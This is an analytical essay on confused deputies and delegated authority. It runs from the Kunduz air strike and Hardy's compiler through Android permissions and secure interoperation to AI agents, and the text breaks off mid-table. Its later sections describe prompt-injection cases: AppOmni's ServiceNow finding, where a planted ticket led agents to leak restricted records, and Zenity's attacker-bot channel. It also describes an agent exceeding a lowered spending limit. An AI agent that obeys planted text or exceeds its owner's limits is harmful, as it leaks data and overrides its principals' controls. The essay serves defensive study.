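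Comparing regions does not support the stronger claim either. The heaviest fighting was in the south and east, where the less restricted American, British and Canadian troops operated, so the Taliban did not generally avoid the troops who were freest to fight them. This doesn't prove that caveats were harmless, because cautious governments had reason to choose quiet areas for their soldiers. Saideman and Auerswald themselves say that American reinforcements in the south began to push insurgents north in April 2009. That could explain part of the violence around Kunduz, but not the recruitment that had begun four years earlier.

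The arrival of several thousand American troops in the northeast in March 2010 might have provided a better test. If restrictions on the Germans had been the main problem, these less restricted troops should have reduced the violence. The Institute for the Study of War's *Reversing the Northeastern Insurgency* reports that they did, and that insurgents lost many key districts, although ISAF had too few soldiers to hold the cleared areas. But the German research institute SWP (2010) reports that incidents rose by 39 percent in Kunduz and 140 percent in Baghlan during the first nine months of that year. It concludes that neither the Americans nor a change in German tactics in July had stopped the escalation.

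These accounts are less contradictory than they seem. Troops who go looking for insurgents cause more clashes at first, so incidents can increase while the insurgents lose ground. The two institutes may also have looked at different months. Giustozzi and Reuter agree that American special forces pushed the Taliban back. But the Americans brought extra soldiers and different tactics as well as looser rules, so even a clear success would not have shown how much the rules mattered.

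The evidence supports the weaker claim that reluctance among ISAF's contingents gave the Taliban time to organise in the north. Caveats were partly a cause of that reluctance and partly an expression of it. The evidence does not establish that the Taliban went there because of the caveats. Better evidence might be an order from a Taliban commander that mentioned the German limits, or a change in Taliban tactics soon after the German rules changed in 2009. Kingsley, like Saideman and Auerswald, interviewed people who could say a great deal about the coalition's frustrations, but interviewed no insurgents.

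### The Kunduz air strike

On the night of 3 to 4 September 2009, a German officer near Kunduz called in American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers. The strike killed civilians, including two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight. Hanan later took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgment describes how the officer got the aircraft.

Insurgents had hijacked the tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers then got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from the German base, and the insurgents brought in villagers to help siphon off the fuel. An informant told the base about the hijacking at around 8 p.m. Shortly after midnight, a surveillance aircraft found the tankers and sent the base video of them, which showed vehicles and many people. The informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that there were no civilians.

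At 12.48 a.m. the aircraft left because it was low on fuel. A German sergeant asked ISAF headquarters for a replacement and learned that he could have one only if the base declared "troops in contact", meaning that ISAF soldiers were facing insurgents. At around 1 a.m. the German commander, Colonel Klein, made that declaration, although no soldiers were literally in contact with the enemy. Two American F-15s reached the sandbank about ten minutes later.

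The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people on the ground, but Klein refused. He repeatedly asked the informant whether civilians were present, and the informant repeatedly said no. At 1.49 a.m., on Klein's order, the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs. Nobody has established how many people died. The German federal prosecutor thought about 50 people had probably been killed or injured, while Germany made payments for 91 dead and 11 injured. According to ECCHR's *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case*, a senior German general had earlier given a range of 17 to 142 deaths.

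International humanitarian law allowed Klein to attack Taliban fighters and the tankers, unless he expected civilian harm that was excessive compared with the military advantage. ISAF's rules of engagement gave civilians more protection, and headquarters had made aircraft available only to troops in contact with the enemy. In its account of the night, the court did not say which rules of engagement the American crews followed, so it is unclear whether they could have bombed the tankers on their own judgment.

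Klein lacked an aircraft, and ISAF set the condition for getting one. He met it by making a declaration, which headquarters accepted. Germany had already relaxed some of its limits on offensive operations, and there was intelligence about a planned attack on his base with vehicles full of explosives. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that he used the Americans to escape Germany's caveats.

The people involved could check very little of what the others told them. Headquarters relied on the base for whether soldiers were in contact with the enemy, and the judgment mentions no separate check before the F-15s left. The pilots could see people around the tankers but could not tell Taliban fighters from civilians, because they dressed alike. The pilots also could not question the informant. Hanan claimed that the pilots had demanded further reconnaissance, but a German court found that he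 had not offered suitable evidence for this. The pilots also recommended heavier bombs than Klein chose, so they were not always the more cautious side.

Klein had more information, but his most important source was a single informant, whom he reached through another officer and an interpreter. The man had been reliable a few days earlier, and his description matched the video, which made him more believable. But the match covered only what a camera could see, so it could not confirm that the people by the tankers were all insurgents. A low pass by the F-15s might have given civilians a chance to flee, although fighters could have escaped too. The federal prosecutor concluded that there was no time for further reconnaissance or precautions. This is open to doubt because the tankers had been stuck for hours, although the insurgents were removing fuel during that time.

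The prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010 because a war crime of this kind required an intention to cause excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed Klein's statement that he had expected no civilians. The prosecutor also considered any breach of ISAF's own rules irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful. The European Court later found that Germany had not violated its duty to investigate the deaths properly. Neither decision settles whether Klein should have had the aircraft. Headquarters had a rule limiting who could call for them, but headquarters relied on the person making the request to say whether the rule was met.

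## The confused deputy, from a 1980s compiler to Android phones

A commander near Kunduz got aircraft by making a declaration that headquarters accepted, but in the standard example of a confused deputy, the user only typed the name of a file. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story, which took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

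### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into a form a computer can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging information there.

Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its staff changed the compiler to collect statistics in another file in SYSX. Ordinary users could not write in that directory, so the staff gave the compiler its own permission, a "home files license", which let it write to any file in the directory where it was stored. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file named BILL.

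A user learned this file's name, ran the compiler and named BILL as the output file for debugging information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested write access. The operating system found that the compiler had a license for SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging information.

Every permission check passed. The user was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The operating system never checked whether the user could write to BILL, because the request to open the file came from the compiler. The user therefore had the authority to overwrite the records through the compiler, without permission to write to them directly.

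Hardy considers several obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging information in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want it there. It could refuse only the file name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging information had been correct at first, but it became dangerous when the staff gave the compiler a new right for an unrelated purpose.

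### Ambient authority

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having rights from two sources, the user who ran it and its license. It was supposed to use the license to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging information, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which rights to apply.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls rights like these ambient authority. They apply to whatever a program does, no matter who asked for it, and the program does not choose which of them to use. The paper compares this to a door that opens by itself for anyone it recognises. A caretaker who carries keys can use only the tenant's key when running an errand for the tenant. With automatic doors, the caretaker cannot make that choice and may walk into a room the tenant has no right to enter. File permissions on Unix, a widely used family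 of operating systems, work like the automatic doors. A program names a file, and the system opens it or refuses.

Tymshare first tried adding a command that let the compiler "switch hats", or choose between the user's rights and its own. If it had chosen the user's rights, its request to open BILL would have failed. But some programs needed more than two sets of rights, and the company's computers also had separate mechanisms for rights over things other than files. The rules for opening a file were already so complicated that Hardy needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" when he last wrote them down.

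### Capabilities and their critics

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies something and also carries the right to use it, and that programs cannot forge. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging information would supply a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to supply. The compiler would use the user's capability to write the user's output and its own to write the statistics, so it would not need to examine file names or switch between its own permissions and the user's.

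Something similar is possible on Unix. *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, describes a launcher program that opens the output file with its own limited rights and passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler receives a number that stands for this file and cannot reach other files by guessing other numbers.

Critics objected that capabilities spread too easily. If holding a capability is enough to use a file, any program that holds one can give it to another, so the file's owner has to trust every holder to protect it. In 1984, Boebert gave an example with two levels of secrecy. Bob may read both secret and public files, but he must not copy secrets into public ones. Alice, who works only with public files, has a capability to write to one of them. She stores that capability in the file itself. Bob reads the file, finds the capability and can use it to write secrets there.

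Miller and colleagues reply that a well-designed system controls how capabilities travel. A program can send a capability only to another program that it can already reach, so two unconnected programs cannot share capabilities. The system can also distinguish capabilities from ordinary data. Bob could then read Alice's text but could not take a capability out of the file, and Boebert's attack would fail. An owner who may later want to withdraw access can give out a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the file. Once the owner switches the forwarder off, the capability stops working for everyone who has it, including people who got it second-hand.

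The reply works for systems designed this way, such as KeyKOS, which Hardy's later company built. It is weaker where a capability is a secret string, because any channel that carries text can also carry the string. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's attack works on systems that do not distinguish capabilities from data, although some designers of string-based systems have found ways around this. Even if Alice cannot give Bob her capability, she can still use it for him whenever he asks.

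Capabilities also do not prevent every confused deputy attack. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) studies the problem in a small model programming language. It defines a program as safe if, for each protected file, an attacker either cannot influence the final contents or could have written the same contents directly. Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, in which the attacker chooses the file, but not attacks in which the deputy chooses the file and the attacker influences only its contents. For example, a web server may copy a visitor's text into a database that the visitor cannot write to. The server rightly has a capability for the database, but the visitor's text may still do damage there.

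Rajani and colleagues instead propose tracking provenance. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write a value with a low-trust label to a protected file. If the tracking also covers indirect influence, such as a visitor's answer deciding which of two values the server writes, it stops every attack of this kind in their model language. But tracking slows programs down and can block harmless ones.

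Supporters of capabilities acknowledge some of these limits. In *Confused deputy*, a July 2026 post to a mailing list, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system makes confused deputies impossible. William Leslie replied that a programmer can still build one by putting a deputy's capabilities in a table and letting clients choose from it. Mark Miller said that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to identify things, but that many normal deputies do not meet this strict condition. (An AI agent that picks files and recipients from the text it reads does not meet it either.) Miller thinks most normal deputies are safe anyway, though this simple argument cannot prove it. Capabilities therefore make it much easier to write a safe deputy, but they do not guarantee that a deputy is safe.

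### Android apps as deputies

Android gave each app its own permissions instead of all the user's rights. At first, the user approved these permissions when installing the app. Apps could also send each other messages, called intents, and offer each other services, so one app could get another to do something the first had no permission to do. Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) named the problem in *Permission Re-Delegation* and tested how common it might be.

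They collected 872 apps in 2010: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. Each app has a manifest, a file that lists its permissions and the parts that other apps may call. The researchers counted an app as at risk if it had sensitive permissions and a part that could run in the background and that any other app could call. They found 320 such apps, or 37 percent, including 11 of the 16 that came with Android.

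An app at risk is not necessarily vulnerable. It might check the caller's permissions while it runs, which the manifest would not show, or it might do nothing sensitive for its callers. The researchers looked for such checks in 50 randomly chosen apps with public parts and found only one that used them to protect a background part. They then examined the 11 system apps more closely. They wrote a program that traced function calls and searched for a path from a public entry point to an action that required a permission. When it found one, they built an attack to test whether the path worked.

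They found 15 vulnerabilities in five apps that came with every Android 2.2 phone. The Settings app, for example, switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS on or off when it received a message from its own buttons, but it accepted the same message from any app, so an app with no permissions could control all three. Another attack made the Desk Clock app sound an alarm, vibrate and keep the phone awake until the user shut down the clock's process. None of the attacks gave a visible sign that another app was responsible. The researchers reported the problems to the Android team, which confirmed and fixed several of them.

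The search probably missed some vulnerabilities, because the program could not follow every kind of function call. But the researchers built no attacks on the 309 at-risk apps from the Android Market, so the 37 percent figure does not show how many apps were exploitable. Demissie, Ceccato and Shar (2020) later detected 30 vulnerable apps among 595 open-source ones (about 5 percent). They used a different method on different apps, so the lower figure does not show that Android had become safer.

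Programmers continued to make similar mistakes. InfoQ (2025) reports that apps commonly call the function that checks a caller's permissions and then ignore the result. Android 16 added default protection against a related attack, in which a malicious app gets another app to forward an intent to an app component the attacker wants to trigger. However, apps can opt out if the protection interferes with legitimate use, according to Google's guide for programmers, *Intent redirection* (Android Developers).

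### Reducing the deputy's rights

Felt and colleagues did not want to rely on the developers of deputies, who have little reason to be careful because the attack does not harm their own app. They objected to capabilities for the same reason, since a badly written deputy might use its own capability when it should use the requester's. They wanted the operating system to enforce a rule regardless of what the developer did.

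Their defence, IPC (inter-process communication) Inspection, reduces an app's permissions whenever it receives a message from another app. The deputy keeps only the permissions it shares with the requester.

Suppose a requester may read the calendar, while a deputy may read the calendar and send texts. The requester asks the deputy to text tomorrow's appointments to a certain number. The deputy's permissions shrink as follows:

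{calendar, texts} ∩ {calendar} = {calendar}

The deputy can still look up the appointments, but the operating system will not send the text. If the deputy passes the request to a third app, that app handles it with only the permissions that all three share. A request can therefore lose permissions but never gain them as it moves from app to app. Later designs apply this idea to chains of AI agents.

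The operating system starts a separate instance of the deputy for each request that requires a reduction, so that the reduction doesn't affect an instance the user is already using for something else. Felt and colleagues built a version for Android that stopped all the attacks they had found.

But the rule blocks useful services as well as attacks. If the user pressed a button in the requester to text those appointments to a colleague, the text would still fail. The requester's developer could ask for permission to send texts, but then the requester could send them at any time and for any purpose.

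Some real apps would have had this problem. Beer Cloud, which found bars that served a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner to identify the bottle. Under the new rule it would have needed permission to use the camera, although it never used the camera itself. The scanner already asked the user before doing anything sensitive, so the rule would not have made this safer. A file browser named Blackmoon would have needed internet access to share files through Gmail. ScrobbleDroid, which published the songs a user played, would have needed four more permissions to work with the phone's music player. The player had to keep track of its playlist, so the system could not start a separate instance for each request. The player could avoid losing permissions only by limiting requests to apps that had all the permissions it had.

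A defence meant to limit rights would thus have pushed these apps to collect more rights. Felt and colleagues suggested that Android could instead ask the user to approve the combination when it was needed, for example by letting both apps send this one text. They did not build this for Android and said that a study would first have to test whether users understood such questions.

### Three rules for a handover

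The intersection is one of three simple rules for deciding which rights apply when one program acts for another. In the calendar example, the intersection equals the requester's rights. To make the two differ, suppose the requester may also use the camera but the deputy may not.

| Rights that apply | In the example | What the rule permits | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deputy's | Calendar, texts | Every service that the deputy offers | The requester can send texts through the deputy |
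| The requester's | Calendar, camera | Anything that the requester could do itself | The deputy cannot send texts for the requester, but it gains the camera |
| The intersection | Calendar | Only what both could do | The deputy can neither send texts nor use the camera |

Android 2.2 used the deputy's rights. This is convenient for developers, but it is safe only if every deputy checks its callers properly.

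If the deputy uses the requester's rights, the requester can't gain extra access through it. Siu and colleagues apply this rule to a case where an employee who can't read a personnel database asks for everyone's salary from an AI agent that can. But the rule can give the deputy rights that its user never approved. A malicious deputy can then use the camera for itself while it handles the request. Hardy saw the same danger in the compiler, since anyone who ran it lent it their own rights. Limiting the deputy to the rights that it and the requester share avoids both problems, but lets it do the least.

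None of the three rules would have worked for Hardy's compiler. It could overwrite the billing records if it used its own rights, and it could not write the statistics if it used the user's rights or the intersection. It needed the user's rights for one file and its own for another during the same task. Capabilities allow this because a right comes with each file instead of applying to the whole task.

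### When two apps cooperate

In the cases so far, the deputy was careless at worst, but two apps can also work together deliberately. Suppose one app may read the calendar but not send texts, and another may do the reverse. A user might think each is harmless. But if the same criminal wrote both, the apps can combine their permissions to text the user's appointments to a stranger.

The intersection rule does not prevent this, even though the apps share no permissions. If the texting app asks the calendar app for the appointments, the calendar app loses its access to the calendar while it handles the request. But it can read the calendar beforehand, when no other app has sent it a message, save a copy in its own files, and then reply with that copy. The texting app keeps its permission to send texts, because IPC Inspection does not reduce an app's rights when it receives a reply. It can then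 send the appointments to the stranger without either app breaking the rule.

Felt and colleagues chose not to reduce an app's rights after it receives a reply. Otherwise Beer Cloud would have lost access to the user's location as soon as the barcode scanner answered, and it could not have found a nearby bar. But reducing rights after replies would not stop two colluding apps. The texting app could save what it received and send it later from an instance that still had its full rights, because all instances of an app share the same files. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that their defence controls who can trigger an action, not what an app does with information it obtained legitimately.

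Bugiel, Davi and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android*, noted that most proposed defences dealt with confused deputies but that none also dealt with colluding apps. Their system monitors messages between apps and controls access to shared files and local network connections, which apps could otherwise use to bypass the monitoring. Such a system could forbid any communication between an app that can read the calendar and an app that can send texts, but this would also stop an honest calendar app from passing a reminder to an honest messaging app.

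Apps can also communicate in ways that are hard to monitor. Marforio and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of the Communication between Colluding Applications on Modern Smartphones*, built several hidden channels between Android apps and measured how much information each could carry. They tested two defences, TaintDroid, which follows sensitive data through apps, and XManDroid, which monitors communication between them. Neither detected all the channels. The experiment shows that collusion is practical, but it did not measure how often criminals use it. A ban on communication between two apps may therefore fail even if the operating system enforces it on every channel it monitors.

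## Two secure systems joined: the secure interoperation problem

On an Android phone, one operating system applies the same rules to all the apps. When two organisations connect their systems, each system keeps its own rules, and the connection can allow violations of those rules even if both systems still enforce them correctly. Gong and Qian (1994), in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, studied how to detect such violations and how hard they are to avoid.

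In one example, a corporation buys a research organisation. At the research organisation, Alice supervises projects and may read Bob's files, but Bob may not read hers. At the corporation, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and may read his files. After the merger, Charles gets access to Alice's project papers, which seems natural. But if Bob also gets access to Diana's filing cabinet, he can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles, even though neither organisation has changed its internal rules and nobody has deceived anyone.

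### Two principles and a graph

Gong and Qian set two conditions for safely connecting two systems. The principle of autonomy requires that any access allowed within one system still be allowed after they are joined. The principle of security requires that any access denied within one system still be denied, even by an indirect route. Without the autonomy condition, an administrator could make the merger secure by taking away Diana's access to Charles's files, which would prevent her from doing her job. New access between the two systems is allowed unless someone has explicitly forbidden it.

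They represent each system as a graph in which every person, program or agent is a point, and an arrow from x to y means that x can use y's rights. (In their simplest version, everyone owns one file, and the arrow means that x can read y's file.) Arrows combine, so if x can use y's rights and y can use z's, x can use z's too. Within a system, the arrows never form a loop, because a loop would let everyone in it use each other's rights.

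Suppose that a1 can use a2's rights in system A, and b1 can use b2's rights in system B. The owners want to add a link from a2 to b1 and another from b2 to a1.

| Links added | Resulting path | New access inside A | New access inside B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 → b1 | a1 → a2 → b1 → b2 | None | None |
| b2 → a1 | b1 → b2 → a1 → a2 | None | None |
| Both | a1 → a2 → b1 → b2 → a1 | a2 gets a1's rights | b2 gets b1's rights |

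Each link is harmless alone, but together they form a loop that lets a2 reach a1 through b1 and b2, and b2 reach b1 through a1 and a2. Both forbidden routes need both links, so removing either link repairs both systems. The theory gives no reason to prefer removing one link over the other.

The merger has the same structure, with Alice as a1, Bob as a2, Diana as b1 and Charles as b2. Gong and Qian mention only that Bob can reach Alice's files, but Charles can also reach Diana's files through Alice and Bob.

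### Checking links and choosing them

Checking a given set of links is easy. A computer works out whom each member can reach, directly or indirectly, and compares the result with what each system allowed before. Gong and Qian prove that the work grows at most with the cube of the number of members. For a thousand agents, that is roughly a billion basic steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

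When the check fails, finding the largest set of links that can safely be kept is much harder. Gong and Qian prove that deciding whether a safe set with at least a given number of links exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed set quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds such a set quickly in every case, and most experts doubt that such a method exists.

The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, which is to find the fewest arrows to delete from a graph so that no loops remain. Gong and Qian replace each point u in that graph with a tiny system in which u1 can use u2's rights. Arrows into u now lead to u1, and arrows out of u now leave from u2. Any original loop then becomes a route from some u2 back to its u1, which the tiny system forbids. Removing the fewest links to make the systems safe is therefore the same task as deleting the fewest arrows to break every loop.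 So the problem is hard even when every system is as simple as A or B.

Guaranteeing a safe set only slightly smaller than the largest is also hard. Unless NP-complete problems have a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a set within a fixed number of links of the largest, however large that number is. A fast method might still guarantee a certain percentage of the largest set, a question Gong and Qian left for later work. NP-completeness also concerns only the worst case, so a program may well find the largest safe set for many real networks.

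These results assume simple, fixed permissions. *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1996) reports that the problem is undecidable in a general setting, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

### When agents join every day

A company that adds agents daily can still keep its network safe by considering proposed links one at a time and accepting each one that passes the check together with all the links already in place. This is simple and fast, but which links the company accepts depends on the order in which it considers them.

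Suppose a1 can also use the rights of another agent, a3, and the owners want links from b2 to a1, from a2 to b1 and from a3 to b1. The links from a2 and a3 are safe together, but each conflicts with the link from b2. If someone requests the link from b2 first, it blocks the other two. An early link, perhaps from a forgotten trial, can therefore block several more useful ones. To find the best set, the company would have to reconsider all the links, which is the same hard problem, and adding new agents later might change the answer.

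The number of links is also a crude measure of usefulness. In one of Gong and Qian's examples, removing two links to keep one gives more access overall. Finding the arrangement with the most access, direct and indirect, is NP-complete as well.

A change inside one system can make old links unsafe. Suppose a retailer keeps its ordering agent and its payment agent apart, and a supplier does the same with its sales agent and its invoicing agent. The ordering agent can use the sales agent, and the invoicing agent can use the payment agent. These links are safe until the supplier adds an assistant that the sales agent can use and that can use the invoicing agent. The supplier is free to connect its own two agents, but doing so also connects the retailer's, because the ordering agent can now reach the payment agent through three agents at the supplier. The retailer may not know about the change.

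A network's layout can reduce the checking needed to show that it is safe. Gong and Qian prove that if every system connects only to one central system, and each connection is safe by itself, the whole network is safe. The same is true of any tree, a layout without rings, because a route that leaves a system through one neighbour must return through the same neighbour. Checking each connected pair is therefore enough, and a newcomer that joins one existing system requires only one check.

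When systems are connected in a ring, every pair can pass a security check even though the whole ring gives someone forbidden access. Agents that share a folder or a mailbox may form a ring without anyone planning it. Checking the systems in pairs is therefore safe only if the owners know about every channel between their systems.

Gong and Qian also suggest postponing some decisions until the agents are running. If two links are unsafe together, the system could keep whichever link someone uses first and disable the other. This avoids an arbitrary choice in advance, but an attacker could use an unimportant link early to block an important one.

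### The cascade problem

Every access control in the merger worked as intended. In a related problem, an attacker defeats two moderately strong protections one after the other. The National Computer Security Center described this problem in 1987 in US guidance on military networks, which *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* (Abrams, Child and colleagues, 1990) revised.

The guidance concerned multilevel secure systems, which hold information at several levels of secrecy and must keep each level from users who lack clearance for it. Because most of these systems could leak, officials approved each one only for a certain range of levels, and a wider range required stronger protection.

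Suppose one system holds Top Secret and Secret information, and all its users have at least Secret clearance. Another holds Secret and Confidential information, and all its users have at least Confidential clearance. A link between them carries only Secret information. An attacker's malicious program in the first system relabels a Top Secret document as Secret. The document crosses the link, and a malicious program in the second system relabels it as Confidential. A user with only Confidential clearance can then read it.

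Each system had to resist leaks only between neighbouring levels, but the whole network had to keep Top Secret documents from people with Confidential clearance. The link added no protection because it correctly carried a document labelled Secret.

Abrams and colleagues cite an argument by Lee that defeating two weaker systems is roughly as hard as defeating one strong system if the flaws in the two systems are independent. But independence is difficult to demonstrate, because both systems may use the same software or share a design error.

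Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The comparison did not test attacks, but it is a reason to doubt that a second agent will stop an injection that has deceived the first.

The cascade problem is easy to miss because the Secret link follows the guidance, which let a system send information only to a system approved for the information's level or a higher one. Staff could apply this rule knowing only their direct neighbours, but finding a cascade requires knowing the approved ranges of all the systems in the network.

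A quick test compares every pair of ranges. If each pair either has no level in common or has one range entirely inside the other, no cascade is possible. Millen and Schwartz (1988), in *The cascading problem for interconnected networks*, proved that this condition is sufficient and sometimes necessary. The two systems in the example fail the test because they share only the Secret level and neither range contains the other. The test ignores the actual links, so they would fail even if they were not connected. A failed test is therefore a reason to look more closely, not proof of a problem.

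The owners could cut the link, replace one of the systems with a stronger one, or control more strictly which software people install. As with Gong and Qian's problem, finding a fault is easier than repairing it at the lowest cost. According to *A Soft Constraint-based Approach to the Cascade Vulnerability*, earlier methods could find a cascading path quickly, but finding the best correction is NP-complete.

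### When no single body sets the rules

Gong and Qian expected an administrator responsible for the whole network, or a committee from the individual systems, to choose the links. This isn't always possible. Abrams and colleagues point out that the US Department of Defense and NATO could not treat their systems as one network, because they had different policies and no common authority. Such organisations needed a written agreement on what to exchange and how each side would protect it.

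Reid and colleagues address the same difficulty for AI agents in their 2026 framework. They distinguish deployments by how much governance the agents share. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can in principle see every link and run Gong and Qian's check itself.

When several organisations share an agreement, each governs only its own agents, usually cannot inspect the others' and keeps logs that stop at its own boundary. Reid and colleagues suggest common message formats, shared definitions of important terms, signed records and joint tests of the whole system. Joint tests matter because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In the retailer's case, the agreement could also require the supplier to announce new internal connections, so that someone can repeat the check.

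In what Reid and colleagues call open environments, agents deal with strangers and no central body sets the rules, so nobody can require all agents to carry a verifiable identity or order a dangerous one to shut down. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every outside agent as possibly hostile. An organisation can then restrict its agent to a narrow task with few tools, or give it more freedom and join others in adopting voluntary standards, for example for proving who operates an agent. The technical standards for such proofs are mature, but there is no widely trusted body to issue the proofs.

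The framework is a guide to possible controls and does not prove that any combination of them is safe. Its account of open environments is partly a projection, because some of the developments it describes have not happened on a large scale.

A company in an open environment can still use the graph to protect its own side by treating all outsiders as one agent that holds all their rights. The owner of system A would then not allow both a link from a2 to an outsider and a link from an outsider to a1, because the two outsiders might be connected. The owner could let a1 use outsiders and let outsiders use a2, since a1 may use a2 anyway. This check needs no information about other companies, but it rules out many links that would have been safe. It also preserves only the separation between the company's own agents and does not limit what outsiders can do through a2.

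### What free text changes

In the older theory, access works in one direction. Alice can read Bob's files without giving Bob any control over her. But if Alice is an agent built on a language model, Bob can put a prompt injection in his file and perhaps make her a confused deputy. Each access right may therefore also create influence in the opposite direction. Inside system A, a2 could influence a1 through its replies, even before anyone connects A to B. Gong and Qian's assumption that each system is secure on its own may therefore be false.

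Attackers try to manipulate agents through the content those agents read. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 injection attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The figure does not show how many succeeded.

It is also harder to say which arrows exist, since an agent's response can depend on the request's wording. To be safe, an analyst has to draw every arrow that might exist, and the check may then reject most of the links that make the system useful.

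The links between systems can also change after a security check, and the check cannot cover links that did not yet exist. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which a prompt injection led an agent to set up a new chat connection, through which it accepted messages from an attacker's bot.

Permissions can also change while agents negotiate. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent whose owner lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during several days of talks. The agent checked the limit only at the beginning, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The owner can correct the limit at once but cannot cancel the deal without the seller's agreement or a dispute process.

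Gong and Qian assumed that every member of the network has its own name. On Moltbook, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Two agents that appear unrelated may have the same operator, who can secretly pass anything between them.

Structured messages restore some of the older assumptions. If the retailer's ordering agent can send only a product number, a quantity and a delivery date, it cannot ask the sales agent for anything else. An ordinary program can check those fields without a language model. Reid and colleagues consider this one of the most effective technical controls for handovers between agents.

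But two companies can use the same field differently. The retailer might mark an order as "authorised" once a manager has approved the budget, while the supplier takes the word as permission to charge the account. An automatic format check would accept either use.

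## ServiceNow, 2025: an agent with few abilities recruits one with more

Gong and Qian assumed that somebody chooses the links between the members of a network, but on some platforms for AI agents, the software creates many of the links by default. ServiceNow sells one such platform, which companies use for help desks and other internal services. An employee with a broken laptop, for example, opens a ticket, where support staff record their work. The platform's AI features, called Now Assist, include agents that can read and edit these tickets.

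In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni published a finding by Aaron Costello, who led its research on online business software. Text he had planted in a ticket caused one agent to recruit a more capable one, which then gave confidential information to a user who was not authorized to see it.

### How the agents find each other

A company can combine several Now Assist agents in a fixed workflow, and agent discovery lets agents cooperate without one. If an agent cannot complete a task alone, a component called the AiA ReAct Engine can hand part of the task to another agent. A second component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable agent.

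AppOmni lists three conditions for this, all met by default. The language model has to support discovery, and both models that customers could choose at the time did. The agents have to be on the same team, and the platform automatically puts all agents deployed to the same chat assistant on one team. The agent being recruited also has to be marked as discoverable, which happens when someone publishes it.

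Administrators could easily miss what these settings do together. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* (2025) explains that a discoverable agent starts when it matches something a user says. The page does not mention requests from other agents, so an administrator relying on it might think the setting affected only requests from users.

The number of possible handovers grows faster than the number of agents. In a team of ten, each agent might recruit any of the other nine, for 90 possible handovers. Publishing an eleventh agent to the same assistant adds 20 more, and nobody has to approve them individually.

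### The planted ticket

Costello used two agents that came with the platform. One, here called the ticket reader, could read and summarise tickets. The other, the record editor, could read, create and update tickets and similar records. He deployed both to a chat channel that only an administrator could use.

He also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. As this user, he opened a ticket and put instructions for AI agents in its description. He described copying text from a restricted ticket as a necessary part of the job, and suggested finding other agents if help was needed.

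The administrator then asked the ticket reader to work on the new ticket. The ticket reader treated the planted text as instructions but could not edit records, so the platform brought in the record editor. The record editor opened the restricted ticket and copied its description into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read it.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the attacker's text sits in a record until someone else's agent reads it. In other tests, Costello got agents to make an ordinary user an administrator and to email the contents of records to an outside address. The possible damage depended on which tools the team's agents had.

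These tests show that the attack can work, but not how often. AppOmni does not give the number of attempts, and ServiceNow's *AI Agents FAQ & Troubleshooting* (2025) warns that repeating a run may give different results. There are no known victims. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue from MIT, classes the finding as risk research, not an incident.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on during the tests, but AppOmni does not say whether it was set to block attacks. According to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, the protection only logs suspected attacks by default, and customers can choose to block them as well. If blocking was off, the planted text would have got through even if the detector had recognised it.

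It is also unclear whether the attack works with all settings at their defaults, because it requires tools that run without a person's approval. In a separate test from October 2025, AppOmni found that an agent with the same name as the record editor asked for approval before creating records. The tools for reading and updating records may have had a different default.

AppOmni had a commercial interest in the subject: on the day it published the finding, AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents, and Costello's article recommends it. ServiceNow confirmed the mechanism, so there is little reason to doubt it on these grounds. The commercial interest warrants more caution about Costello's remark to The Hacker News that companies not closely examining their settings are "likely already at risk". AppOmni did not publish a count of companies with vulnerable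 settings.

### Two people and two agents

The attack depended on differences in access rights, which determine the records an agent can use, and in tools, which determine what it can do with those records. The administrator could open tickets that the ordinary user could not, and the record editor had tools that the ticket reader lacked.

| Who starts the agent | Ticket reader alone | Ticket reader with the record editor in its team |
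|---|---|---|
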